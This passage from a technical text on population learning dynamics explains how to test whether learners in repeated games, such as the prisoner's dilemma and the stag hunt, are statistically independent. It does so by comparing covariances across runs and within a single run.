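| One toss sets everyone's probability of cooperating to 0.4 or 0.6 | 1.24 | 10.2 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Averaging learners after 50 steps | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.95 |

If N · Var(G) levels off as N grows, the covariance is at most of order 1/N. If it grows in proportion to N, the covariance does not vanish and the product form is wrong for g even in the limit. The growth from 1.24 to 100 is much easier to notice than the value of 10.2 at a single population size, which might look like a small variance because the standard deviation of G is only 0.1.

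The correlation, C/v, is also worth calculating, because it can be close to 1 even when the covariance is tiny, as with the averaging learners.

One choice of g can miss dependence that another would detect, so the test should cover every component of the strategy. In the earlier example of a toss between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, dependence appears in the probabilities of cooperating after a defection but not in the first moves.

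An even simpler check for payoffs compares the average of π(s, s′) for two learners from the same run with the average for two learners from different runs. Learners from different runs are independent by construction, so the second average is the product form, and the difference between the two averages is the product form's error. With the toss between 0.4 and 0.6, the average in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is 2.24 within runs and 2.25 across runs.

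The test could also show whether the selfish learners' covariance falls in proportion to 1/N at a fixed learning rate, as the matching learners' covariance does. The proofs leave this open. If it does, N · Var(G) will level off as N grows. If N · Var(G) keeps growing, the part of the coupling bound that contains η reflects real dependence between learners. The most informative starting conditions would be close to a tipping point, such as a stag hunt with an initial variance at which the equation switches from hare to stag.

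### Why pairs from one run are not enough

A single run with 1,000 learners contains 499,500 pairs, and it is tempting to use them as a large sample. But they all share the same history. If w is the variance of g among the learners in one run, the covariance over all pairs of different learners in that run is exactly

−w/(N − 1).

This follows because deviations from the run's own average sum to zero. That is true for any population and any learning rule, so the result can't be used to judge whether learners are independent.

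A single coin toss can set every learner's probability of cooperating to 0.4 or 0.6. In a run with 600 cooperators among 1,000 learners, the covariance over pairs is then −0.00024, whereas the covariance across runs is +0.01. The positive covariance doesn't show up in a single run because subtracting the run's own average removes the effect of the toss, which shifted everyone together. Adding learners would only give a more precise estimate of that one toss's outcome.

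Following one run for longer reveals more of the dependence between learners only if the shared influence changes over time. A population that cycles will eventually pass through all its phases, but if a population has settled on left, a longer run will not show that it could have settled on right. Reusing one list of starting strategies in every run also hides part of the dependence. In smooth fictitious play with observed mean play, only the starting strategies are random, so all such runs would be identical.

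Pairs from one run can still show dependence between fixed partners or neighbours, because the pairing rule or network distinguishes these pairs from all others.
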